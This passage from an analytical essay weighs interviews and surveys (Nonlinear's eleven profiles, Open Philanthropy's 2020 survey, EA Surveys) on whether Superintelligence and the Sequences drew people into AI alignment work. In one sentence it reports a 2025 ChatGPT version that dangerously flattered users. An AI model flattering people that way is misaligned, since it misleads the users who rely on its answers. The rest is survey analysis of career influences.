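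Casper has also moved away from the book. For the first few years he thought about AI mainly through Bostrom's ideas, and to some extent Yudkowsky's. In 2022 and 2023 he began to think governance was a bigger bottleneck than technical tools. Harvard Kennedy School now lists him as an assistant professor of public policy, and he says he spends about half his effort on governance.

He told Shapira that he puts the chance of doom from AI at 5 to 10 per cent, which he considers enough to make preventing it the top priority. But he expects far more disasters to come from people who ignore known precautions or want to cause harm than from careful developers whose systems surprise them. One of his examples is a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users dangerously in 2025. He thinks researchers understood this fault well enough by the end of 2023 to have prevented it. He would now like to halt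 research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. These views make his account of the book more believable, since he has little reason to praise it. But he was speaking eight years after the event, and he called the route from Bostrom's book into the field "reasonably well-trodden", so he knew how such stories usually go.

### Emmons and a choice of topic

Scott Emmons gives the book less credit. According to the interviewer, Emmons had wanted to do academic research since high school, where he worked on network science, and he went on to study maths and computer science. In his first year at college he took an ethics course and read *Practical Ethics* by the philosopher Peter Singer, which interested him in utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences for everyone. He then read *Superintelligence* and material from 80,000 Hours,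 effective altruism's careers organisation. This reading turned his general interest in research into an interest in AI safety. He was doing a doctorate at Berkeley when he gave the interview.

Emmons would very likely have become a researcher without Bostrom. The reading influenced what he researched, but the profile doesn't show how much of that influence came from the book and how much from 80,000 Hours. Singer may have mattered more than either. A maths student who had just become interested in doing the most good for everyone was likely to take an argument about human extinction seriously wherever he found it. The profile is only a few sentences long, in the interviewer's words, and gives no dates.

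### A listener who did not become a researcher

Other people found the book disturbing but changed very little, at least at first. Tobes (2024), in *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, describes listening to the audiobook while cycling round a London park in the summer of 2018. A Google DeepMind researcher had told him the year before that human-level AI was coming soon, and he hadn't really believed it. Bostrom's case sounded like science fiction to him, and he was more worried about getting sunburnt, though he followed it well enough to summarise it years later, including the orthogonality thesis and the long list of safeguards that don't work.

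The worry grew over the next few weeks. At an event for people working in policy, he said he couldn't see how anyone would set policy to manage the danger. A friend told him that experts expected powerful AI to take at least 40 more years, and he felt somewhat better. By early 2023 he had a vague sense of doom most mornings. He thought this might have come from the rapid advances at OpenAI, all the posts he had been reading about AI risk, the winter, or his lack of secure funding for his own project. That Easter he was reviewing his career with AI risk in mind, and in June he hosted an event on AI governance for about 70 people.

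*No-one in my org puts money in their pension* ends there. Tobes doesn't say that he became an alignment researcher, so he doesn't belong with Turner, Casper and Emmons. He also warns that his memory is only "so so". He listened to *Superintelligence* in the year that Casper read it, and the first action he records taking in response came about five years later.

### How these accounts compare with those that credit the Sequences

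The most obvious difference is that the researchers who credit Superintelligence changed direction faster than those who credit the Sequences. Turner applied for an internship within weeks of accepting Bostrom's conclusion and started it about six months later. Casper says he changed direction in the year he read the book. Soares, the quickest of the Sequences group, took about fifteen months.

This difference rests on two people, because Emmons's profile has no dates. A fairly ordinary explanation is that Turner and Casper read the book when the field had internships, published lists of open problems and a recommended set of textbooks, almost none of which Kumar had in 2008. If we count from when Turner read the Harry Potter serial, he took about a year and a half or more to reach a summer internship, which is slower than Soares. Other readers of Bostrom took longer still. Tobes and the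 physics student who read the book in 2016 each took about five years.

Both groups included people with technical training. Turner was doing a doctorate in AI, Emmons was studying maths and computer science, and Casper was working in bioinformatics, while Soares, Kumar and Saunders had all studied computer science. A clearer difference is that Turner and Casper, and apparently Emmons, were students who could redirect a degree, while Soares and Wentworth left jobs. Three people are too few to show that the book appealed especially to students, who may simply have found it easier to act on what they read.

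The two groups differ more clearly in the people and organisations around them. The Sequences group all took part in MIRI's programmes, while Turner and Casper interned at CHAI and Emmons did his doctorate at the university that houses it. Casper and Emmons also came to the book with an interest in effective altruism or utilitarian ethics, whereas Soares arrived with his own plan to save the world, and Turner had spent a year reading Yudkowsky.

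Turner could go in either group, because he read both texts and credits *Superintelligence* in one post and the Sequences in another. If he were grouped with those who credit the Sequences, Casper would be the only researcher left with a dated account of going into alignment because of the book.

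## How common are these accounts among people in the field?

Around 2022, an interviewer at Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, asked eleven people how they had come to work on AI safety. The eleven included Turner, Casper, Emmons, Kumar, Shovelain, Saunders, Wentworth and Bajgar. Counting how many of the eleven credit Bostrom or Yudkowsky gives a first, very rough idea of how often people in the field do so.

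### The eleven interviews

The remaining three people entered the field with little obvious influence from either author. Ethan Perez was looking for a useful way to apply his computer science degree when he came across a suggestion from 80,000 Hours that machine learning research could do a lot of good. He enjoyed his first project and went on to a doctorate. While there he moved towards safety, particularly after reading *AI Safety via Debate*, a paper on having AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

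At school, Dan Hendrycks read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a work of moral philosophy that motivated him to work exceptionally hard. In Hendrycks's first year at college, when the alternative was quantitative trading, Bastian Stern suggested that he work on AI. Vael Gates was doing a neuroscience doctorate at Berkeley when an interest in computational models of the mind led them to CHAI, through which they discovered effective altruism, the rationalists and AI safety.

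| Person | Influence credited in the profile | Effect described |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turner | *Superintelligence*, after *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* | Bostrom's book convinced him that AI safety was a big problem |
| Casper | *Superintelligence* | switched from biology to statistics and machine learning |
| Emmons | *Superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours, Singer's *Practical Ethics* | turned a general interest in research into one in AI safety |
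| Kumar | the Sequences | first met existential risk and alignment |
| Shovelain | posts by Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list | chose university courses with existential risk in mind |
| Saunders | early rationalist and effective altruist material | none stated |
| Bajgar | Wait But Why, then AI conferences | began studying machine learning, later grew worried |
| Perez | 80,000 Hours, then *AI Safety via Debate* | went into machine learning, then moved towards safety |
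| Hendrycks | Kagan's book, then Stern's advice | worked harder, then chose AI |
| Gates | CHAI | first met AI safety |
| Wentworth | none clearly credited | knew of AI safety at college, later noticed that *Embedded Agency* resembled his own work |

In an opening summary, the interviewer counts three people who named *Superintelligence* as particularly important to their decision and three who named 80,000 Hours. The first count matches the profiles, but only Emmons's and Perez's profiles mention 80,000 Hours. The third person presumably mentioned it in an unpublished part of the conversation.

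Only Kumar credits the Sequences by name, so counting by title makes them look much less important than Bostrom's book. Counting anything Yudkowsky wrote adds Shovelain and Turner, which puts him level with Bostrom at three each. Five of the eleven name something by at least one of the two authors. A generous count would be seven, adding Saunders, whose "early rationalist" reading very probably included Yudkowsky, and Bajgar, who mentions a Wait But Why article that drew on Bostrom's work.

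Three out of eleven is 27 per cent, but a sample this small gives only a rough estimate for the whole field. If the interviewer had drawn the eleven at random from the field, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share who would credit *Superintelligence* would run from about 6 to about 61 per cent, so the book could be an unusual way into the field or the most common one. If the true share were 6 per cent, a sample of eleven would include three or more such people only about one time in forty, and if it were 61 per cent, three or fewer would turn up about as rarely.

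The sample was not random either, as the interviewer points out. All eleven knew something about effective altruism or the rationalists, and most were active in one of those communities, where people recommend Bostrom and Yudkowsky to each other. A software engineer who joined a company's safety team because the job looked interesting would be much less likely to be in the sample. Gates asked not to be considered an AI safety researcher, so the sample arguably has ten members.

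### Whom Open Philanthropy asked

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds efforts to get people into longtermist work, surveyed 217 people who were doing such work or were interested in it. It asked which programmes, texts and groups had helped them, so that it could decide what to fund. It paid respondents $200 each and told them to expect the questionnaire to take two hours, though its staff later guessed that three was more accurate.

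Nobody could take the survey without an invitation. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected advisers in fields such as technical AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people who met four conditions:

- They did longtermist work or were interested in it.
- Open Philanthropy or its advisers expected their careers to do an unusual amount of good.
- They had come to the advisers' attention, or risen in their estimation, since the middle of 2017.
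- They knew effective altruism, or someone in it, well enough not to find the questions strange.

The guideline for the second condition was that an adviser should be willing to give up a one-time $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being magically barred from the field.

Of the 242 people invited, 217 answered, so the few who declined can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem. Some advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about, and leaders of several, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute, commented on its design. Stern, who had steered Hendrycks into AI, checked the data. In such a small community it would have been hard to find knowledgeable people with no connection to the influences under study, but someone who worked on alignment and had never met this circle had almost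 no chance of being invited.

These respondents were not all alignment researchers. *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) sorted them by the work they seemed likely to do. Technical AI work was one of many categories, which also included AI policy, other government policy, global priorities research, and "meta" work (mostly recruiting and supporting other people in the movement). Another large category was people whose plans were unclear, partly because many were young. A student who read Bostrom and went into recruitment therefore counts the same in these results as one who went into alignment.

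The survey's timing also affects how often each source appears in it. Open Philanthropy wanted recent recruits, but respondents had on average first heard of the relevant ideas in 2015. It estimates that people typically took two to four years to go from hearing the ideas to being known to its advisers, and that most of the influences it recorded had their effect between 2015 and 2018. This timing strongly favors *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. It disadvantages the Sequences, because someone who read them in 2009 and was already well known in the field by 2017 would usually not have qualified. It also disadvantages LessWrong, since activity on the forum was at its lowest in 2016–17.

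### Four measures of influence

Open Philanthropy measured influence in four ways. It first asked respondents to think of anything since the age of eleven that had increased the good they could expect to do, compared with people of similar ability and background. Later it asked them about each item on a list of 34 organisations, written works and meeting places connected with effective altruism.

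| Measure | What respondents did | What Open Philanthropy counted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top factors | chose the four most important things from their own answers | each item's share of all 867 choices |
| Free-text mentions | described freely what had helped them | share of respondents who mentioned the item at all |
| Impact points | rated each of the 34 influences | each influence's share of all points |
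| Top influences | chose up to three, mostly from the 34 | each influence's share of all choices |

Respondents were not asked what brought them into alignment. They could credit a book with teaching them to reason more carefully, or with introducing them to a future employer's ideas, even if it didn't change their choice of field.

The points worked as follows. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped me a lot" 10, and the three corresponding degrees of hindrance were worth −1, −3 and −10. Each respondent could give the top rating to at most three influences. They could also tick more than one rating for the same influence, and Open Philanthropy then took the average. Someone who answered that a book had both slightly hindered and helped them would give it

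$$\frac{-1 + 3}{2} = 1 \text{ point.}$$

On this scale, one reader whom a book helped a lot counts as much as ten whom it helped slightly. That ratio is a judgement call, and a different one would have favoured different influences.

Open Philanthropy also gave each respondent a weight, which was its best guess at how much good their career would do. If $v_{ij}$ is the number of points respondent $i$ gave to influence $j$, and $w_i$ is the respondent's weight, then the influence's weighted share is

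$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i w_i v_{ik}}$$

where the bottom line adds up the points for every influence. Suppose the reader who gave the book 1 point has a weight of 20, and a second reader with a weight of 100 rates it at 10. The book gets 20 + 1,000 = 1,020 weighted points, nearly all of them from one person. OpenAI, for instance, did much better on the weighted measures than on the unweighted ones, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer. For most influences the weights made only a moderate difference.

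The four measures gave somewhat different rankings, so Open Philanthropy recommended trusting them about equally. It published only the ten highest scorers on each because it worried that readers would judge low-scoring organisations too harshly.

### Where Bostrom and Yudkowsky came

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists seven influences that ranked near the top among respondents on most of the measures, including the works of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The others are 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and the works of Peter Singer.

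LessWrong was in a second tier, with OpenAI and the Center for Applied Rationality, that ranked near the top on some measures and much lower on others. Open Philanthropy had asked respondents to credit Yudkowsky's writing separately from the forum. This helps distinguish the influence of the Sequences from that of LessWrong, but a reader who found the Sequences on LessWrong and stayed for the discussions had to divide credit for one experience between two lines of the questionnaire. Respondents may have divided credit for Bostrom in the same way, between his writing and his institute.

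The survey doesn't show how much of Bostrom's credit belongs to *Superintelligence*, because his category covered all his works. Yudkowsky's category also covered all his writing, including the Sequences. For alignment, *Superintelligence* probably accounts for much of Bostrom's share. The Sequences' part of Yudkowsky's share is harder to guess, since so many people came to him through his Harry Potter serial.

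Written works as a whole received 20 to 30 per cent of the credit that respondents gave to the listed influences. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent, and discussion forums and local groups received the remaining 10 to 20. Only one measure, the top factors, let Open Philanthropy compare these influences with the effect of meeting particular people. On that measure, people such as friends and mentors received about 30 per cent, and the share for written works fell to about 15.

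The 15 per cent figure overstates the influence of written works because it excludes most of what respondents thought had mattered to them. About 62 per cent of the 867 top factors were things like a supportive family, an altruistic temperament or the effective altruism community in general, which Open Philanthropy did not sort by source. Written works made up about 15 per cent of the other 38 per cent. That is roughly 6 per cent of the total, or about 50 choices, across all the books, blogs and articles named.

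The figures for single influences are smaller still. On the unweighted version of this measure, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and Bostrom's institute came third, fourth and fifth, and fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents chose each. Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's works could have reached 16 only by coming first or second, and probably neither did, since 80,000 Hours and local groups shared the lead on the weighted version. If so, fewer than about 8 per cent of respondents put Bostrom's writing among the four things in their lives that mattered most for the good they could do, and the same goes for Yudkowsky's.

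A text in the top tier therefore did well compared with other things effective altruists had made, but no influence got more than a tenth of the impact points. The highest-scoring influence got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, whereas Open Philanthropy had thought beforehand that a few might be more than 100 times as important as the rest.

In the interviews, three people in eleven credited *Superintelligence*. If 8 per cent of the field credited the book, a random sample of eleven would include three or more such people about one time in twenty. The gap between the two results could therefore be chance, but it is more likely that they measured different things. The Nonlinear interviewer was interested in how people got into AI safety, and a book about AI risk is an obvious answer. Open Philanthropy asked people in several fields about their lives since childhood, so they could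 also name much earlier influences, such as their mothers.

### Negative responses

Open Philanthropy classed 10 of the 34 influences it asked about as rationalist or close to it. On average, respondents were more likely to feel negatively about these influences than about the others, and more likely to report that these influences had done harm, although some rationalist organisations and texts scored highly.

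Respondents reported much less harm than help from these influences. For all but a few of the 34, negative ratings made up less than a tenth of the points. But the survey reached only people who were still interested in longtermist work in 2020, so it missed anyone whom the Sequences had put off entirely. It therefore probably understates how divisive rationalist writing is. An influence can recruit many people while driving away others who might have been just as useful.

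### How people first heard of the ideas

Bostrom's writing was a far less common first exposure. Open Philanthropy read each respondent's account of how they had come across effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and existential risk, and tagged it with up to three sources. About 4 per cent of respondents, or nine people, first met the ideas in a class at school or university. All but one of these classes were in philosophy, and the other was in computer science. Even fewer respondents first met the ideas through Bostrom's work, which surprised Open Philanthropy.

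With so few people, the exact order doesn't mean much. A commenter on the results calculated that the true figure behind the 4 per cent could easily be anywhere from about 2 to 8 per cent. Still, Bostrom introduced surprisingly few people to the subject for one of the most influential authors in the survey. His readers probably mostly knew the ideas already, and he persuaded them or spurred them on. Turner came to *Superintelligence* this way. If his experience is typical, surveys that cover only where people first heard of an idea will miss most of Bostrom's influence.

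Personal contact was the most common first exposure, at about a quarter of respondents. Someone the respondent knew had played at least some part in 79 of 217 cases (36 per cent). Open Philanthropy credited the book if a friend casually recommended *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent went on to spend hours on LessWrong, but credited the friend if the friend had done much of the explaining. Someone else tagging the same answers could have moved quite a few people from one category to the other.

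Thirteen people found two parts of this world separately and only later learned that they were connected. Often the two were the rationalists and effective altruism, or Bostrom and effective altruism. These people could correctly give at least two answers when asked what brought them in.

The blog Wait But Why, which Open Philanthropy had left off its list of 34, was the nearest thing to a surprise in the survey as a whole. It mattered to only a few respondents, but as a first exposure it did half as well as Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Some respondents had found the blog's article on AI, and others its article on careers, which links to 80,000 Hours. Those who found the AI article had read Bostrom's arguments in Tim Urban's words, as Bajgar did, so a count of Bostrom's readers would leave them out.

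### Has the share changed?

Later surveys have mostly covered effective altruism as a whole. The main one is the EA Survey, which is open to anyone in the movement and has asked since 2014 where respondents first heard of effective altruism. Many respondents care mainly about global poverty or animals, so the survey is a poor substitute for one of alignment researchers. In one earlier edition, people who favoured work on AI and the long-term future were about twice as likely as the whole sample to have come through LessWrong, so the figures below are probably too low for alignment researchers.

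In the 2014 survey, 39.1 per cent of respondents had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 that share had fallen to single figures. The share who said LessWrong had helped them get involved after they had heard of the movement also fell, from 44.1 per cent in 2014 to about 20 per cent from 2017 onwards, so most of this decline came well before the recent boom in AI.

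Part of the drop may come from a change in how the survey reached people. Organisers shared an early edition partly through LessWrong, which would have brought in many of the forum's readers. In 2022, only 27 of more than 3,500 respondents arrived through a link from the forum.

But the advertising can't easily explain everything. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss compared respondents who had joined the movement in different years. Newer members were less likely than older ones to have first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong. All of them had reached the survey through the same channels, so the simplest reading is that the share of people arriving through LessWrong really declined. The main alternative is that people who arrived through LessWrong stay longer than others, which would overrepresent them among older members. Sleegers and Moss warn about this sort of distortion.

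Other routes have since grown. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 17.1 per cent of the people who had got involved that year had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 16.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 15.2 per cent from a podcast, usually Sam Harris's. Two years later, Sleegers and Moss reported that 22.6 per cent of all respondents had first heard of it through personal contact, 13.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent through books, articles and blog posts combined.

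One commenter on the 2022 results wondered whether LessWrong and similar sites had become worse at recruiting, or whether there were now more ways into the field. More ways in would lower LessWrong's share even if it brought in as many people as ever. A third possibility was that any site reaches its most receptive readers in its first few years and has fewer left to convert afterwards. This seems plausible for the Sequences, since Yudkowsky had finished most of them by 2009.

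As a field grows, more newcomers will know somebody in it, and the texts that convinced the first generation will get less of the credit, even if those texts brought in the people the newcomers know. Shlegeris, for instance, might reasonably tick "personal contact" because of Soares, who had come to the field through the Sequences.

*Superintelligence* is harder to track over time because the survey groups all books, articles and blog posts into a single answer. Some respondents specify which one they mean. In 2022 they named Singer's books most often, then William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, then *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. In 2024, 220 people gave details, and Yudkowsky accounted for 3.7 per cent of the authors they mentioned, compared with 34.7 per cent for Singer. Bostrom was not in the top five. However, respondents were naming books that introduced them to effective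 altruism, and *Superintelligence* would be an unusual answer.

The share of new alignment researchers who credit *Superintelligence* may well fall, because it is no longer almost the only book on the subject. By about 2022, the Nonlinear interviewer thought it might not be the best one to recommend, and suggested *Human Compatible* by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. A student who starts with Russell's book may learn much the same argument as Casper did without ever reading Bostrom's.

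Surveys closer to the field have generally asked about other things. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* brings together several from 2021 and 2022, which covered what help newcomers wanted, what people planned to do after an introductory course, and how machine learning researchers rated the risks. In one of them, Gates interviewed close to 100 researchers and found that only 39 per cent had heard of AI alignment, so Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing had not made the subject common knowledge among them.

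The charity AI Safety Support ran one of these surveys in early 2021. An organiser of the survey estimated from the timing of the responses that half had come from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. This suggests a large audience for AI safety that the older surveys had no category for, but it doesn't show that half of all newcomers started with videos, since Miles may just have advertised the survey well. In the comments under the same analysis, the organiser of another programme mentioned a survey of 70 people on which arguments about AI risk had converted them. That is very close to the question here, but the organiser offered the results only privately.

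## How far can the accounts be trusted as evidence of what caused a career change?

The surveys and interviews all depend on people knowing what changed their minds. Open Philanthropy could partly check this because its 2020 survey asked respondents for the four most important things in their lives and later asked for their top influences, mostly from a list of 34. Anyone who had named a listed item among their four should have chosen it again from the list. The survey's analyst looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about 20 per cent had left out such an item and chosen something they hadn't named among their four.

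### How well do people remember?

The share of these stories that are false could be lower or higher than a fifth. Only about ten people in the sample were inconsistent, so the rate among all 217 respondents could easily be half as high or one and a half times as high. Some of the inconsistencies are probably harmless, since a person with five roughly equal influences may well pick different ones two hours into a questionnaire. But the check also misses some of the worst errors, because someone who has told the same mistaken story for ten years will give the same answer both times.

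The answers also depended on whether respondents were looking at a list. Local effective altruism groups came first or tied for first on the weighted measures when respondents answered from memory, but fourth or seventh when they used the list. With the list, Open Philanthropy rose from 13th or 15th to first or second. The analyst advised readers to mostly ignore its rank because Open Philanthropy ran the survey, could see who had given each answer, and had funded other items on the list.

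The analyst suspected that people asked whether an organization helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. But a list can also remind people of help they had forgotten, so unprompted answers aren't obviously more accurate. Soares and Turner at least chose to write about Yudkowsky and Bostrom without a list to prompt them.

A different error could make a text look less important than it was. Respondents thought, on average, that the best age for them to have met these ideas was 16, about four years earlier than they did. The analyst doubted this answer because respondents might want to look like people who would always have welcomed the ideas, or might remember their younger selves as thinking more like their present selves than they did. A researcher who misremembered in this second way would say that a book had only pointed them towards something they already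 cared about. Soares says almost exactly this about the Sequences. He wrote it about a year after reading them, which makes a serious error less likely, but a reader whom they had changed much more deeply could come to write the same thing.

Simple stories are also easier to write down. One effective altruist began a very long account of coming to take AI risk seriously by explaining that trial and error takes more words to describe than a single convincing article does. The Nonlinear interviewer gave each person about a paragraph, which is enough space to mention a book and perhaps a workshop.

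Some recent accounts are even further from the person's own words. Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), asked people who seemed to be doing high-impact work how they had got there. The stories published in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* are lightly edited summaries by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, so a phrase that makes one event lead neatly to the next may be Claude's.

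### Should the friend or the text get the credit?

When a friend had recommended a text but done little of the explaining, Open Philanthropy's analyst credited the text, so "My friend recommended I check out the Sequences" counted toward the Sequences. The analyst reasoned that anyone could have made the recommendation, but another text could not have replaced the one recommended. This choice affected about one respondent in ten.

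This reasoning works for someone with many friends who read LessWrong, because if one had kept quiet, another would probably have mentioned the Sequences before long. It is much weaker for someone with only one such friend.

Josiah Lopez-Wild told an interviewer that he wouldn't have taken AI safety research seriously without his conversations with Daniel Herrmann, a fifth-year student in logic and philosophy of science at the University of California, Irvine. Herrmann talked about alignment a lot, more because it interested him than to recruit anyone. Lopez-Wild came to find the problems interesting too, and to see that he might have the skills to work on them. Moral arguments didn't persuade Lopez-Wild, though this may be partly because Herrmann didn't offer any.

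The analyst would have counted Lopez-Wild under personal contact, since Herrmann was the main influence, so the rule works in clear cases. The reason for the rule is weaker, because some friends are irreplaceable and some texts can be replaced. Another long book might have had the same effect on Turner as *Superintelligence*. The analyst conceded that the survey did not otherwise try to measure whether an influence could be replaced, and that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

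Credit for a career change can also add up to more than 100 per cent. Suppose a student enters the field because a friend recommends the Sequences and they persuade her. If she needed both the recommendation and the Sequences, each could be given 100 per cent of the credit, for a total of 200. Making the shares add up to 100 requires a convention, and Open Philanthropy needed several. It counted half a mention for each text when a respondent named two in one answer. It also gave MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality half the credit each for training programmes they ran jointly, as Salamon, the centre's co-founder, had recommended.

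Crediting the text makes more sense for a funder than for a biographer, because a funder can put the same book in front of thousands of students but can't give each of them Herrmann as a colleague. There was also no especially prolific recruiter to pay, since no individual had introduced more than two of the 217 respondents.

If a biography leaves out a person's friends, readers may not learn why that person opened the book. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes recalls that he decided to read about AI after many surprising conversations about it, and only then started the audiobook of *Superintelligence*.

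### Readers who did something else

Rose describes the 2020 survey data as mainly about success stories. It includes very little about people who started towards longtermist work and turned back, or who never started but might have done under other conditions. Few people write about a career they didn't take up, so such people are hard to find, but a handful of accounts exist.

In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization*, Wise (2022) says she read a lot of LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and disliked the idea of directing resources towards AI risk. She could see how a misaligned AI might end everything, but she was dedicated to global health and didn't want a rival cause. The only concrete thing to do seemed to be giving money to MIRI, and she didn't understand how MIRI's work would help. The people involved also seemed to all be Californian tech guys, and that wasn't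 her culture.

Six years later, a friend and co-worker of Wise's who had once worked at MIRI became very worried that powerful AI would arrive soon. The friend was a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who had pledged part of her income to charity, and Wise felt she was one of her own people. Wise began to take the danger seriously only then. She still didn't become a researcher. She kept giving to global health and to effective altruism's community-building, and began encouraging other people to consider work on global catastrophes.

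If a survey asked Wise for her first exposure, the right answer would be LessWrong, but we would learn almost nothing from it about what persuaded her. Her friend was also much harder to replace than the analyst's rule implies. Plenty of people could have repeated the arguments to Wise in 2017, but another Californian programmer might well have had no more effect on her than the Californian programmers she read in 2011.

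Ryan Kidd had a similar delay. According to his summary in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, he read LessWrong and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at school, but did not expect human-level AI to come soon until he met the idea again through effective altruism around 2020. He now helps lead MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Someone could easily count him as one of LessWrong's successes today, although in 2015 he would have looked like a reader it had failed to recruit.

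Others try to enter the field and leave. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, Möhn (2020) describes four years of attempts. He began as a research student in Kagoshima, Japan, running experiments on interrupting AI systems that learn by trial and error. He took part-time work when he needed money and had nine months of funding from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Two funds then turned him down, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Wentworth's work.

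He blamed gaps in his maths and machine learning, results that weren't obviously good enough, and too few relationships with people who could vouch for him. He would not move nearer to other researchers, for family reasons. He had also come to prefer software development, because he could tell when a program worked but doubted whether his research was useful.

Neither the Sequences nor *Superintelligence* appears in what Möhn wrote about his motives at the time. In his first LessWrong post, in 2016, he said he thought it good to work on existential risk because he cared about the current and future state of humanity, and that he had chosen AI safety because he had studied computer science. He had read MIRI's research agenda by then, and he knew of a philosopher in Nagano who had taught a course on *Superintelligence*, but neither fact shows that a text recruited him. He may have read something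 influential and not mentioned it, but there is no evidence for that.

Möhn's start looks a lot like Soares's. Both had studied computer science, taught themselves from books and hoped to join a MIRI programme. MIRI invited Soares to a workshop, and a paid job followed. Möhn applied to its summer fellows programme and, by his own account, narrowly missed a place. Their circumstances differed in many other ways, including where they lived, so getting the place might not have made much difference. But anyone who studies only working researchers will include Soares and miss Möhn, and may credit reading for an outcome that was partly due to a selection committee's decision.

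Some people also entered the field without reading the texts. The 50-year-old independent researcher who commented on Wentworth's advice, for example, had never read the Sequences and did not intend to. His case is enough to show that the Sequences are not necessary, much as Wise's first reading shows that LessWrong was not sufficient.

The Sequences could have changed Soares's career even if they had no effect on a thousand other readers, so the lack of accounts from those readers doesn't make his less likely to be true. It does matter when someone uses his story to estimate how strongly the Sequences affect readers in general.

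### What the shares leave out

An example with invented figures helps here. Suppose 10,000 people read a text and 50 of them go into a field of 200. All 50 credit the text, and the other 150 people in the field have never read it. Then

$$\frac{50}{200} = 25\%$$

of the field credits the text, though only

$$\frac{50}{10{,}000} = 0.5\%$$

of its readers entered. An admirer could quote the 25 per cent and a sceptic the 0.5 per cent, and both would be right.

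Neither figure says how many of the 50 would have entered without the text. Let $a$ be the number who would have come anyway, through a friend, a course or another book. Let $d$ be the number of readers who would have entered if the text hadn't put them off. The text's net effect on the size of the field is then

$$50 - a - d$$

The same two percentages fit very different values of $a$ and $d$.

| Invented case | Would have entered anyway ($a$) | Put off by the text ($d$) | Net effect on the field |
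| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text was the only way in | 0 | 0 | 50 more people |
| Other ways in would have worked as well | 50 | 0 | no change |
| The text recruited some and repelled more | 30 | 25 | 5 fewer people |

Every case in the table is possible without anyone lying or misremembering. In the second case, all 50 did come in through the text, but they would have come in some other way without it, and none of them has experienced that alternative. The third case is probably the least likely for the Sequences or *Superintelligence*, but $d$ is unlikely to be exactly zero, given how many respondents to the 2020 survey felt negatively about rationalist influences.

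To estimate $a$, we would need to know what happened to similar people who didn't read the text. If 20 out of 10,000 such people entered the field, we could guess that about 20 of the 50 readers would have entered anyway, and that the text added a net 30 people after subtracting anyone it put off. But similar people are hard to find. Suppose we used a million science graduates who had never read the text, and the other 150 members of the field all came from this group. Their rate of entry would be 0.015 per cent, so readers would look about 33 times as likely to enter. But people who choose to read 600,000 words about reasoning and AI differ from typical science graduates, and whatever made them want to read the text could account for much of that factor of 33.

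### Who writes on LessWrong?

Some of the most detailed accounts, including Turner's and Wentworth's, come from LessWrong. People who post there usually like something about the site or its founder, so they are more likely than other researchers to credit either one. Wentworth remarks that colleagues are surprised to meet an alignment researcher who hasn't read the Sequences, which suggests that newcomers who want a good reception or a grant have a reason to mention having read them.

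The pressure can't be overwhelming, since the 50-year-old researcher openly said that he hadn't. He also warned that LessWrong and its companion forum could be either a big tent for new ideas or a hang-out for researchers who prefer certain problems and styles of work, and that newcomers shouldn't rest their self-worth on how the forums react. Möhn's farewell also first appeared on LessWrong, where it became his most popular article. But an account posted on LessWrong doesn't always mean that the site recruited its author. Möhn had already started his research when he joined to ask how he could earn a living from it.

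Language also limits which accounts are available as evidence. Möhn found that most students at his university didn't understand much English, which cut them off from most writing on AI safety. His supervisor was becoming interested in the subject partly through his own reading, and had found two papers on it, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on Japanese websites. If the supervisor wrote about how he came to the subject, English-speaking readers would be unlikely to see it.

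The best check on the LessWrong accounts is a sample that someone collected elsewhere. In 2023 Bergal's team repeated the 2020 survey with 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Bergal reports how often they listed each influence, unprompted, among the four that had mattered most to their careers:

| Influence | Respondents who listed it | Share of 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
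| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

About one person in nine credited Yudkowsky's writing, though they weren't recruited through a LessWrong post. This is good evidence that his influence doesn't just reflect where people publish their stories. It is weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because the sample came from a funder with close ties to the LessWrong community. When Open Philanthropy invited people through its advisers in 2020, the few who didn't reply seemed more likely to be on the fringes of its social network.

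Bostrom does worse than Yudkowsky in this comparison. Three of Nonlinear's eleven interviewees named *Superintelligence*, but only 12 of these 329 people named anything he had written. As with the 2020 survey, the broader question and the small number of interviews probably explain some of the gap. When people arrived may also explain some of it.

### One of the few books on the subject

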